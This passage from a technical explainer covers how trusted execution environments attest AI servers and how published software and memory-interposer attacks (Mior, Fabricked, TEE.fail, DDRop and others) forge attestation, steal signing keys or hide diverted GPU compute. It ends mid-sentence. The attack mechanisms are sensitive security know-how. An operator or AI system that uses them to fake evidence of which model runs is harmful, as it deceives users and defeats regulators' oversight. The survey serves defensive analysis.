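At peak speed, the 100 undeclared GPUs could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 116 days, about three times as many as GPT-3's training required in 2020. Real training runs don't reach peak speed, and at 40% of it the same work would take about 290 days. If 10% of the GPUs were diverted and ran at peak speed, they could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 116 days. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

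More evidence from the declared machines wouldn't expose the diversion. The regulator would need a complete list of the GPUs in the building and an account of what each one did over the whole period, including the hours when it supplied no evidence.

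## Can an operator defeat attestation with software alone?

Server chip makers promise that a TEE withstands an operator who controls all the other software on the machine. A software-only attack therefore usually breaks that promise, whereas tapping the memory connection exploits a gap that the makers admit to. Wilke's doctoral thesis (2025) examines how well SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP withstand such an operator.

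Such attacks cause leaks or integrity failures. In a leak, the operator learns something from inside the TEE, such as a prompt or a key, but can't change anything there. In an integrity failure, the operator alters the protected program or its data, or gets the hardware to sign a false report about it.

Integrity matters most to a user who wants to know which model wrote an answer. If the operator only reads the prompt, the user loses privacy, but the answer still comes from the attested model. An operator who can write to protected memory can change the system prompt, or swap the weights after the kernel has checked them, and the evidence will still describe the approved software.

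### How a leak becomes a forgery

A leak that exposes a key can also help the operator defeat attestation. The key that a server uses to sign its responses lets the operator sign text from any model. The private key behind the server's certificate lets him carry out the relay attack on early attestation. The attestation key is the most useful, because its holder can sign evidence for software that never ran.

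Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted such a key from Intel's SGX in *Foreshadow* (2018). Their attack worked because processors, to save time, may start using a value before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work has already changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. Cached data is quicker to read, so an attacker can work out the secret value by timing their own reads.

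Foreshadow could read enclave data this way, including the machine's attestation key, which was held in Intel's quoting enclave. With that key, the researchers could produce valid quotes without running any enclave. Intel's scheme at the time used group signatures, which hide which machine signed. This protected the privacy of PC owners, but it also made forged quotes hard to tell from those of honest machines in the same group. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode (low-level processor instructions that the chip maker can update) and gave patched machines new attestation keys.

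### Misdirecting AMD's security processor

Several recent attacks on AMD chips forge reports without stealing a key. AMD's security processor, which measures each guest and signs its reports, also sets up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each 4 KiB page of memory and what they may do with it. The chip checks this table whenever something tries to access main memory. But the table is itself in main memory, and the security processor has to write it there through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip.

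The motherboard's start-up firmware, called UEFI or BIOS, sets some of the fabric's routing rules because it has information about which devices are on the board. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, and nothing checks its signature. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) replaced one of its modules with their own code, and SEV-SNP still turned on.

They found that the firmware couldn't change the routing rules for main memory because the hardware had locked them. It could change the rules for devices. SEV-SNP does nothing important with device memory, but the fabric checked the device rules first, even for the security processor's requests to main memory. The researchers changed those rules to divert the security processor's writes while it was setting up the table. The table kept its initial zeros where the protections should have been, and the security processor continued without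 detecting the failure. The hypervisor could then read and alter a guest's memory and forge its attestation reports.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check that the routing settings were locked. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and records no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read everything in the guest. The summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", the newest of the three generations involved, but the list of fixes goes back to the EPYC 7003 series from 2021.

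#### Mior

*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, reaches the same result in a different way. The researchers believed that the security processor reads some values back after writing them, so discarding the writes would have caused an error. Instead, they redirected the writes to a graphics card they controlled, which stored the values and returned them on request. Start-up finished normally, but part of the real table was never set up, including the entry that protects the table itself.

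According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers then ran two tests. In one, they turned on debugging in a guest that had it disabled and used the security processor's debug commands to read and write the guest's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they copied the measurement of a harmless guest into a malicious one, and the security processor signed a report that described the malicious guest as the harmless one.

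A user's app can't detect the second trick, because the report has a valid signature from a genuine AMD chip, the right measurement, and a fresh nonce. An operator could use it to present a server that logs every prompt, or runs a cheaper model, as the approved server. The report data could even contain the hash of the operator's own encryption key.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, plus a device such as a graphics card. The operator has that control, though an intruder who has broken into one program on the server does not, and servers for AI models usually contain a suitable card. The researchers modified the UEFI to leave the routing settings unlocked. They consider this fair because "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI". They ran the attack on one chip, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but the team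 had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine whose firmware it could change.

#### Related attacks

Some of the same researchers have attacked the security processor in other ways. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, exploited a short gap during start-up in which the host could still overwrite the table. Changing 8 bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. *BreakFAST* (2026) made the security processor perform privileged writes for the attacker.

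*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gave the security processor and the main cores different versions of the same memory. The main cores keep recent changes in their caches, and the security processor normally checks those caches before using a value. A hypervisor could switch this check off. The security processor then used outdated data, and the main cores later overwrote what it had written. The attack needs no modified UEFI and succeeded every time on the two chips tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5.

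Other attacks disturb a guest while it runs. *CacheWarp*, a 2024 paper, showed that a host could undo a guest's most recent changes to its own memory, although AMD had claimed, according to the paper, that SEV-SNP prevents all attacks on integrity. Suppose a login program starts with a variable set to 0, meaning "password accepted", and changes it to 1 when the password is wrong. If the host undoes that change, the guest lets the attacker in. The researchers logged into a protected server and recovered a complete private key, so an integrity failure can also leak secrets. More recently, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* described an undocumented setting that let a hypervisor corrupt a guest's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its temporary data. BadAML, which hides a program in the host's description of the hardware, is another attack of this kind.

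### What leaks from AMD and Intel chips

*SKYFALL*, which became public in the same week of November 2026 as Mior, is a leak involving the fastest cache in an AMD processor, where each address can go into one of several slots. To avoid searching every slot, the processor predicts the right one from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash. For example, if the hash were the sum of the digits, addresses 427 and 850 would both give 13. An attacker who reads from one address can make the processor briefly use data that belongs to the other, and recover that data through timing.

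Researchers already knew of such attacks through virtual addresses, the kind ordinary programs use. AMD had disclosed them in July 2025 and released fixes. The SKYFALL team, from ETH Zurich and Google, found that the processor computes the same kind of hash for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, and that the fixes had gaps. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor skips the usual clean-up and leaves part of the guest's saved state in the cache.

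The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a guest's register values (the data a processor core is working on) and a disk encryption key. The key was easier to capture than it would be in practice, because the researchers had changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the guest one step at a time until the key appeared. SKYFALL does not forge reports, and the team did not extract AMD's attestation key. But an AI server's signing key also passes through the registers, and an operator who captured it could sign answers from a different model.

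Intel's TDX leaks in another way, through memory access patterns. AMD's security notice about the research paper *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory a TDX guest accesses, down to the small blocks in which the processor caches data. The pattern of accesses can reveal the contents of memory, even though the tool doesn't show them directly. For instance, a program that splits a prompt into tokens looks up pieces of the text in a table, and someone who sees which entries it reads may be able to guess the words.

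AMD said in the notice that the paper reveals no new flaw in its products. AMD treats these side channels as known behaviour outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. Intel has long given similar advice. This works for small cryptographic routines, but few developers write a whole AI server that way. These side channels are therefore an exception to the promise to keep out a software attacker, and they affect private prompts more than the identity of the model.

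| Attack | Type of failure | Chips | What the operator must control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Integrity | EPYC 7003 to 9005 series | Hypervisor and UEFI | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Integrity | EPYC 9124 and 9135 tested | Hypervisor | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Integrity | EPYC 9135 tested, Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device | Security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
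| SKYFALL | Leak | EPYC processors | Hypervisor | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | Leak | Intel processors with TDX | Host software | AMD considers such side channels out of scope for its own chips |

### Unpatched machines that still pass

In *SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined two commercial products that relied on SGX. Both accepted machines that lacked fixes for known flaws.

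CyberLink's PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player for PCs, kept accepting unpatched PCs, and researchers showed that an owner could use known SGX flaws to obtain the secrets that protect the films. SGX fixes usually come in a BIOS update from the PC's manufacturer, which may arrive late or never, and many owners don't install it. If CyberLink had refused to serve unpatched PCs, paying customers would have been unable to play their discs.

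Secret Network, a blockchain that processes encrypted transactions inside SGX enclaves, gave every participating machine the same master key. In August 2022 researchers disclosed a flaw that exposed enclave data on some Intel processors, but for months Intel's attestation service did not mark unpatched machines as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues joined the network with a vulnerable machine and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. An AI company that gives all its servers the same private key takes a similar risk, since an attacker who extracts the key from the least secure server has the key to all of them.

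### Recovering from a flaw

Ordinary security patches protect the owner of a machine, who has good reason to install them. A TEE patch instead restricts what the owner can do, so a dishonest owner would rather not install it. The verifier therefore has to require the patch by checking the version numbers in the evidence.

Researchers reported the flaw behind Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. On 26 November, AMD released new firmware for the EPYC 9005 series, which server makers then had to turn into BIOS updates. With the new firmware, the security processor reports a version number of at least 5. A verifier that requires 5 or more will reject servers that lack the fix, but one with a lower minimum will accept servers with or without it. AMD publicly disclosed the flaw and the required version numbers on 14 April 2026, 139 days after releasing the firmware.

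The minimum version number is 28 for the EPYC 9004 series and 29 for the 7003 series. For the 7003 series, AMD also gives a "mitigation bit", a separate marker for this fix, so a verifier that compares only version numbers may miss part of the requirement. The EPYC bulletin that AMD (2026) published in May also has a column for such bits.

Fixes can also depend on earlier fixes. In a notice about a microcode flaw from 2024, AMD warned that EPYC 9005 servers needed a minimum BIOS version before they could load later microcode without restarting. Trying to do this on an older BIOS causes an error.

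Requiring a higher version number should work against Fabricked and Mior, even though both can forge a measurement. The security processor fills in its own version and signs with a key derived partly from that version, and neither attack takes over the security processor. However, one of the flaws in the May bulletin might let an attacker with administrator rights run code on it. An attacker who obtained the permanent secret from which a chip derives its keys could also calculate the keys for later versions, and no update would make that chip trustworthy again. The chip maker would have to revoke the chip's certificates, which it could do only after learning which chip the attacker used.

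A company that runs an AI service also has to replace any secrets the old servers held, such as the keys that sign its answers and the keys that decrypt its model, because an attacker may already have copied them. Replacing these secrets doesn't make leaked prompts private again.

#### Old evidence

Verifiers often keep accepting unpatched machines for a while, which Intel's delayed verification data and lenient sample policy allow. A verifier's signed result can also remain valid until it expires, even if the verifier has since raised its minimum patch level.

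Stored evidence raises a harder problem. Suppose a funding agency keeps signed records of how an AI model scored its applications, as Bicakci proposes, and someone then discloses a flaw in the agency's processors. Rejecting all evidence from the old version would make every earlier record worthless. Accepting records from before the disclosure would let an attacker with a stolen key create a new record and backdate it. The agency can prevent backdating by entering each record's hash in a public log as soon as the record is made. But the log shows only that a record predates the disclosure, and an attacker may have known about the flaw earlier.

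### Do repeated breaks condemn the approach?

Five attacks in about thirteen months, from RMPocalypse to Mior, misled the same AMD security processor. This looks more like a design weakness than a run of unrelated bugs, since the root of trust relies on memory and connections that the operator helps to configure. Each attack had a different cause, so fixing one did not stop the next. Mior worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, and that fix did not stop it. A careful verifier that began requiring version 5 in November 2025 therefore still accepted servers that Mior could defeat. AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated almost nine months later.

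Defenders can reply that all complex systems have bugs, and that people still use browsers and operating systems that need monthly security patches. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for the attacks on its chips that it considers in scope. Attestation has an advantage over ordinary software because a remote user can check whether a server has the patch. TEEs should also be compared with servers that lack them, where the operator can read and change everything without exploiting a flaw. The Mior team says its attack gives a host no new power over ordinary virtual machines.

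Intel's record doesn't settle whether an operator can defeat attestation with software alone. Staleus does not affect Intel's TDX, because Intel doesn't use a separate security processor as its root of trust. But Schlüter and colleagues originally wanted to study how both companies check the routing inside their chips, and gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They could examine AMD's design partly because AMD publishes more of its code. The long list of attacks on AMD may therefore reflect how much of its design researchers can examine, as well as how many flaws it has.

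The defenders are right that these flaws don't make TEEs useless. An operator needs considerable skill and control of the firmware to exploit them, and few would go to that trouble just to swap the model that answers a request for a recipe. But the comparison with browsers is imperfect, because a browser user can install a patch and be safer the same day, while someone who relies on a TEE has to wait for the chip maker, the server maker, the operator and the verifier to act in turn. Until they have, a valid report from an affected chip mainly rules out tampering by operators who don't know how to carry out the attack.

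## What can someone with physical access do?

A person who can open the server can attack the memory modules, which hold most of what a TEE protects. The processor encrypts the data it writes to these modules and decrypts the data it reads back. An attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, to watch or disturb the traffic. Intel and AMD wanted to cover hundreds of gigabytes at full speed, so they chose a form of encryption that doesn't hide repeated values or detect outdated ones. This encryption is built into the processor, so updates can't replace it.

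### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Server processors encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher, in a mode whose output also depends on the memory address. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, explains that identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, a property called deterministic encryption.

Suppose a memory slot holds one digit, and an attacker can get the protected program to write two known digits there before it writes a secret one:

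| Step | Digit the program writes | Ciphertext the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | Secret | 18 |

The third ciphertext matches the second, so the attacker learns that the secret digit is 1 without having the key. The first two steps built a dictionary for that slot. Real memory is encrypted in 16-byte blocks, which have far too many possible values for a complete dictionary, so the method works only when the secret comes from a short list of possibilities.

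### Old data still decrypts

The processor also can't check whether a ciphertext is current, a property called freshness. If the program changes the digit from 0 to 1, an attacker who recorded the earlier ciphertext, 73, can put it back in the slot, and the processor will read 0. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, where the old text still looks valid if someone stops the owner from adding a line.

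### Why Intel gave up the integrity tree

The first version of SGX, on Intel's PC processors, didn't have these weaknesses. *SGX-Bomb* describes how it combined encryption with integrity checks to defend against bus snooping and malicious memory modules. The processor kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it with every write. The encryption used the counter, so the same value looked different in memory each time it was written. The counter also went into a checksum, so an outdated block failed the check.

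The chip couldn't hold all the counters, so most were in ordinary memory, protected by further counters in an integrity tree. Only the top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where an attacker couldn't replace it with an old copy.

PCs with this design could protect at most 128 MB, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025). Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, explain why it didn't scale. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the amount of protected memory by eight. Server SGX supports up to 512 GB, and

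512 GB ÷ 128 MB = 4,096 = 8<sup>4</sup>

so the tree would need four more levels. Each level takes up memory and can force the processor to make another read before it can trust the data.

Intel left the tree out of its server processors, so encryption adds only a small delay to each access. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. It keeps data confidential from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, but not from one who watches as the data changes.

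Researchers have tried to bring replay protection back. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes that the processor start using data before it has finished checking it. The paper reports that this design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative, but it is only a research proposal.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Without the tree, Intel needed another way to prevent aliasing, in which two memory addresses lead to the same location. Aliasing can let software reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. Intel's server processors check for aliases at startup.

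BadRAM, an attack researchers disclosed in December 2024, created aliases with a memory module that reported a false size at server startup. It broke AMD's SEV-SNP with about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. *Rogue Memory*, a web page about the attack, recommends startup checks like Intel's.

Those checks don't help if the alias appears after they run. In 2025 the Battering RAM attack used an interposer that behaved normally during startup and redirected addresses afterwards. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, put the interposer's cost at less than €50. The attack worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory.

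On Intel's server SGX, the attacker could read and write any enclave's memory, because all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so an alias exposes only ciphertext, but the attacker can still copy it and put it back later.

### Stealing the key that signs the evidence

WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, only recorded ciphertext. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000. The Ritual engineer's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the extraction took under 45 minutes.

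Four weeks later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from the same universities extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, again spending less than $1,000. The Ritual engineer puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which an operator already has.

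Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption during signing. Intel's attestation uses a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the software picks a secret one-time number k and calculates

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k (modulo n)

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. The signature consists of s and r. Anyone who learns k can therefore solve the equation for the private key.

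To calculate r, the software works through k a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each group. With four-bit groups, the table has only 16 entries, few enough for a dictionary attack. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry and recognized which one the software read at each step. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key.

*TEE.fail* (2025) obtained the PCK, which certifies a server's attestation keys, from a server with the status "UpToDate". Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

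#### One key, any measurement

With a stolen PCK, an attacker can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign a quote on any computer, even one without a TEE. The researchers produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate", according to the Ritual engineer.

As with Mior's forged reports, the attacker can fill in every value a careful verifier expects, so the forgery passes until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key's certificate.

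Chuang and colleagues applied this to AI workloads that used dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX guests. They ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation. They used genuine GPU evidence from a different computer and forged a quote to make it look as if the software that checks for this was running. The operator of such a service could read every prompt and use any model to respond.

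Protecting the PCK better wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, which gave them the network's master key. An AI server's key for signing responses could be exposed the same way.

#### Results on AMD

Chuang and colleagues achieved less on AMD. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside an SEV-SNP guest. They do not report extracting the key AMD's security processor uses to sign its evidence, so this attack doesn't let an operator claim a false measurement. But an attacker could extract the key that an AI server in such a guest uses to sign its answers.

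A feature in AMD's Zen 5 server chips hides a guest's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone watching the memory bus. The OpenSSL code already followed AMD's usual advice against side channels, since its timing doesn't depend on secrets.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer makes a memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the processor later reads the old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and can do the rest through software.

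DDRop is the first interposer attack to change the behaviour of DDR5 memory rather than only observe it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It is also harder to notice than TEE.fail, which needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus.

On Intel, the attack targets the tables that record which memory belongs to each TDX guest. The TDX module fills each new page of these tables with empty entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the page keeps data the attacker prepared, and the processor accepts it as valid entries. A guest under the attacker's control can then access any location in the server's memory, and this step worked every time.

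De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to forge evidence. They started their own guest and overwrote its MRTD, the hash of its initial memory, with a trusted guest's. The TDX module then issued a valid report with the false value. The attacker can also fake the run-time registers, because the guest's own software fills them and can extend them with the hashes of the approved kernel and containers without loading either.

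This report comes from a real TDX server with its own key, so there is no stolen key to revoke, as there would be with a report forged using a stolen PCK. But the attacker has to keep a compromised server running to produce it.

The researchers also switched on debug mode in someone else's guest. That guest's memory was encrypted with a different key, so they could only scramble the setting, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor could then copy the guest's memory in plaintext and restore the original data, and the guest's evidence still looked normal.

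TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode that adds stronger checks. Intel (2025) recommended the equivalent mode for SGX as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. On TDX, the mode prevents the attack on another guest's debug setting, but the attacker can still forge the measurement of their own guest.

DDRop can also make an AMD SEV-SNP guest use outdated data. De Meulemeester and colleagues report forging evidence only on TDX, but Mior has forged AMD reports without an interposer.

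| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Startup checks block it on TDX and server SGX | Broke SEV-SNP's memory protection |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and wrote SGX memory | Bypassed SEV-SNP's protection against aliases |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key | None reported |
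| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a PCK, which allows forged SGX and TDX quotes | Extracted a program's signing keys from a guest |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Forged a TDX measurement and read a guest's memory | Made guests use outdated data |

### Are these attacks the chip makers' problem?

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but consider them out of scope. AMD writes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published on the day of the TEE.fail disclosure, that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel did not issue CVE entries for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption.

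AMD and Intel disclosed these limits years ago. In *SEV-SNP*, a presentation for AMD, Singh listed attacks on the data buses of a running system as out of scope. Intel stated in its 2021 paper that server SGX had no hardware protection against replay. It now advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

However, the same Intel paper says cloud companies want to be able to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that the provider's technicians and contractors can reach the servers. They add that someone could plant an interposer or swap a memory module before the server is delivered, and that a government could compel the provider to grant access.

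The risk from insiders depends on the building's physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to the Ritual engineer. He argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide because people would have to bring in equipment, install it and retrieve the data. That argument applies better to TEE.fail than to DDRop, which needs only one visit and a small circuit board. At a small hosting company, a technician might be able to carry out such an attack alone.

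Someone with the legal power to compel access may not need an interposer. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are secret demands for customer records, not the contents of communications, so they are a weak example, but other legal orders can reach further. He also suspects that chip makers keep copies of the root keys in their processors, though he calls this speculative. Johnson and colleagues confirm part of this for Intel, writing that it stores a copy of each processor's provisioning root key and derives the PCK from it. Intel could therefore be ordered to hand over the kind of key that Chuang and colleagues had to extract, at least for servers set up this way.

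A customer who already trusts the data centre loses little from these attacks, because the TEE still protects against intruders and administrators who work remotely. The attacks matter much more to someone who chose a TEE to avoid trusting the operator.

Future chips may offer more protection. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 series, but the description is too broad to establish whether these would stop an interposer. *TEE Anchor* says that, as of 2026, it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

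### Networks that closed their doors

The attacks were most damaging to blockchain networks that accepted any machine with a valid quote. WireTap describes using a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and receive the secret from which its nodes derive their keys. It recommends that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties become trusted nodes.

The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already required more than a valid quote to join or began to do so. Secret Network now automatically accepts machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, while other machines need to be on an approved list or win a vote.

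Like Contrast's approved identifiers, such a list stops forgeries made with a key from an unlisted machine. It doesn't protect against a key stolen from an approved server, so the network still needs a custody endorsement or some other reason to trust whoever holds the server.

The engineer told a reader of his essay that current TEEs can't be trusted when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that the most practical remedy today is to use a large cloud company's data centre. An AI marketplace that sends prompts to strangers' servers faces the same choice between open membership and a list of trusted hosts.

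### Machines at home

A list of trusted buildings is no use for consumer machines, because the owner always has physical access. The most likely target on a PC is its TPM.

When the TPM is a separate chip, it communicates with the processor over exposed wires on the motherboard. In 2019 the security researcher Denis Andzakovic read a Windows disk encryption key from these wires as the TPM released it. Thomas Roth, who publishes under the name stacksmashing, did the same on an older Lenovo laptop in 2024, in 43 seconds and with a device that cost less than $10. Requiring a PIN at startup prevents a thief from using this attack, but the owner can still use it because they know the PIN.

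An attacker can use the same wires to defeat attestation. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of NCC Group presented TPM Genie, an interposer that could change measurements on their way to the TPM. The TPM doesn't take the measurements itself, so it would then sign a record of software that the PC had never started.

A TPM inside the processor has no exposed wires, but someone with physical access can still attack it. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor and extracted the TPM's complete secret state from Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, which took two to three hours with the machine. An owner with those secrets could presumably sign any boot record. A TPM quote is therefore weak evidence of what a machine booted if its owner is determined to fake it, even if it is good enough for an employer who wants to find laptops infected with malware.

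#### Do the memory attacks work on laptops and phones?

WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop target server TEEs that laptops and phones don't have. De Meulemeester and colleagues say ordinary users of these devices needn't worry about DDRop. But this doesn't make it safer to send a prompt to a stranger's laptop, since most owners can read an AI program's memory without an interposer.

Older PCs with SGX are the main exception, because their integrity tree and changing ciphertext resist this kind of attack, but they still reveal which memory addresses a program uses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues read these addresses from the unencrypted address lines and could infer secrets from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues later estimated that this setup cost about $170,000. Software attacks such as Foreshadow were a cheaper way to attack the same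 machines.

TSME, the memory encryption on some AMD PCs, uses a new key at every boot. An attacker who snoops on the memory bus of a running machine can probably still learn something, though The Next Web reports that TSME makes bus snooping useless. TSME has no integrity tree, and repeated values may produce repeated ciphertext.

An attacker could fit an interposer in many desktops because their memory modules are removable. Phones and many thin laptops have no memory slot because their memory chips are soldered to the board or stacked with the processor. Attacking these devices would require more skill and better tools, and might destroy them.

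On Darkbloom's network, an owner who managed to tap a Mac's memory could probably read prompts in plaintext, without a dictionary or a stolen attestation key.

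## How does commodity hardware compare with dedicated secure hardware?

An attacker can place an interposer between a server's processor and its memory because they are separate parts with exposed connections. Makers of dedicated secure hardware avoid this exposure by putting the processor, memory and secrets on a single chip, or by sealing several chips in an enclosure that erases the secrets when someone breaks in.

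### Keeping everything inside the seal

A smart card, such as a bank card or a phone's SIM, is a small computer on one chip. It typically has a few dozen kilobytes of working memory and no more than a couple of megabytes for programs and keys. The maker covers the circuits with a mesh of fine wires and adds sensors for light, voltage and temperature. When a sensor detects tampering, the chip stops working or erases its keys. Most cards have no battery, so the sensors work only while a reader supplies power. An attacker can grind down an unpowered card without triggering them, but still has to find and decrypt data in microscopic structures.

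The secure element in a phone is a similar chip on the circuit board. It stores payment card credentials or, in Android phones with StrongBox, apps' cryptographic keys.

A hardware security module (HSM) protects keys for organisations such as banks and certificate authorities. It may be a USB stick, a plug-in card or a box in a server rack. For the most protected models, the maker wraps the circuit board in a film of conductive tracks and casts it in resin. A battery powers the sensors even when the module is unplugged. Drilling through the film breaks a track, which causes the module to erase its keys.

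Dedicated secure devices normally accept only a short list of commands, such as creating a key or signing a hash. Some hardware security modules (HSMs) can also run small programs that their owners write. IBM's 4758, a module from the late 1990s, could sign a statement identifying the program it had loaded, long before SGX existed.

### What the certificates test

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and accredited laboratories check each module against its requirements. At level 3, the module needs a hard enclosure or coating, and removing it would probably wreck the module. If the module has a cover or door, opening it must erase the module's secrets. At level 4, sensors must surround the module so that drilling in from any side also erases the secrets. The module must also react to abnormal temperatures and voltages, and withstand errors that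 an attacker induces.

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, evaluators also try to break the product. Their vulnerability rating runs from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. For smart cards and similar chips, they give each attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and number of samples needed, adding the points for developing the attack to those for repeating it. A chip gets the top rating only if every attack they find scores at least 31 points. A server TEE would probably fall short, because the TEE.fail attack takes only minutes and cheap equipment to repeat.

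The AVA_VAN rating is a better guide to physical resistance than the more familiar EAL grade, which mostly reflects how thoroughly the evaluators examined the design, documents and tests.

### Certified devices that failed

Certification has missed serious flaws. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues published *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, about a code library in Infineon's security chips. The library created keys for RSA, a common encryption and signature method that relies on two secret prime numbers. To save time, it chose each prime p in the form

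p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a are random. This made the primes predictable enough for an attacker to calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take up to about $40,000 of rented computing. Some of the affected products had both FIPS and Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards, and an attacker wouldn't have needed to touch any of them.

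In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's chips. Infineon's code took slightly longer to divide by some values of k, the secret one-time number in an ECDSA signature, than by others. Roche used about €10,000 of equipment to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions and recovered the private key from a YubiKey, a popular login device. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations. Owners of affected YubiKeys couldn't fix them because the devices don't accept firmware updates.

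HSMs have failed too. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University showed that a bank insider could extract keys from an IBM 4758 by sending a sequence of permitted commands. The 4758's hardware was certified at the highest FIPS level, but the weakness was in the banking software it ran. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the company Ledger took over a large manufacturer's certified HSM without logging in, which let them read all its secrets and install a permanent backdoor.

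None of these attackers had to cut through a protective mesh, which is possible but much harder. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky took about six months to read data inside an Infineon chip found in TPMs, using acid and fine needles. TEE.fail also took researchers a long time to develop, but others could repeat it without acid, needles or much risk of destroying the chip. Dedicated devices therefore have a clear advantage against someone who holds the hardware. Their advantage against programming errors is smaller and comes mainly from having less code.

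### Why a large model doesn't fit

The 8-billion-parameter model from earlier takes up 16 GB. The YubiHSM 2, a small USB module, stores 128 kilobytes:

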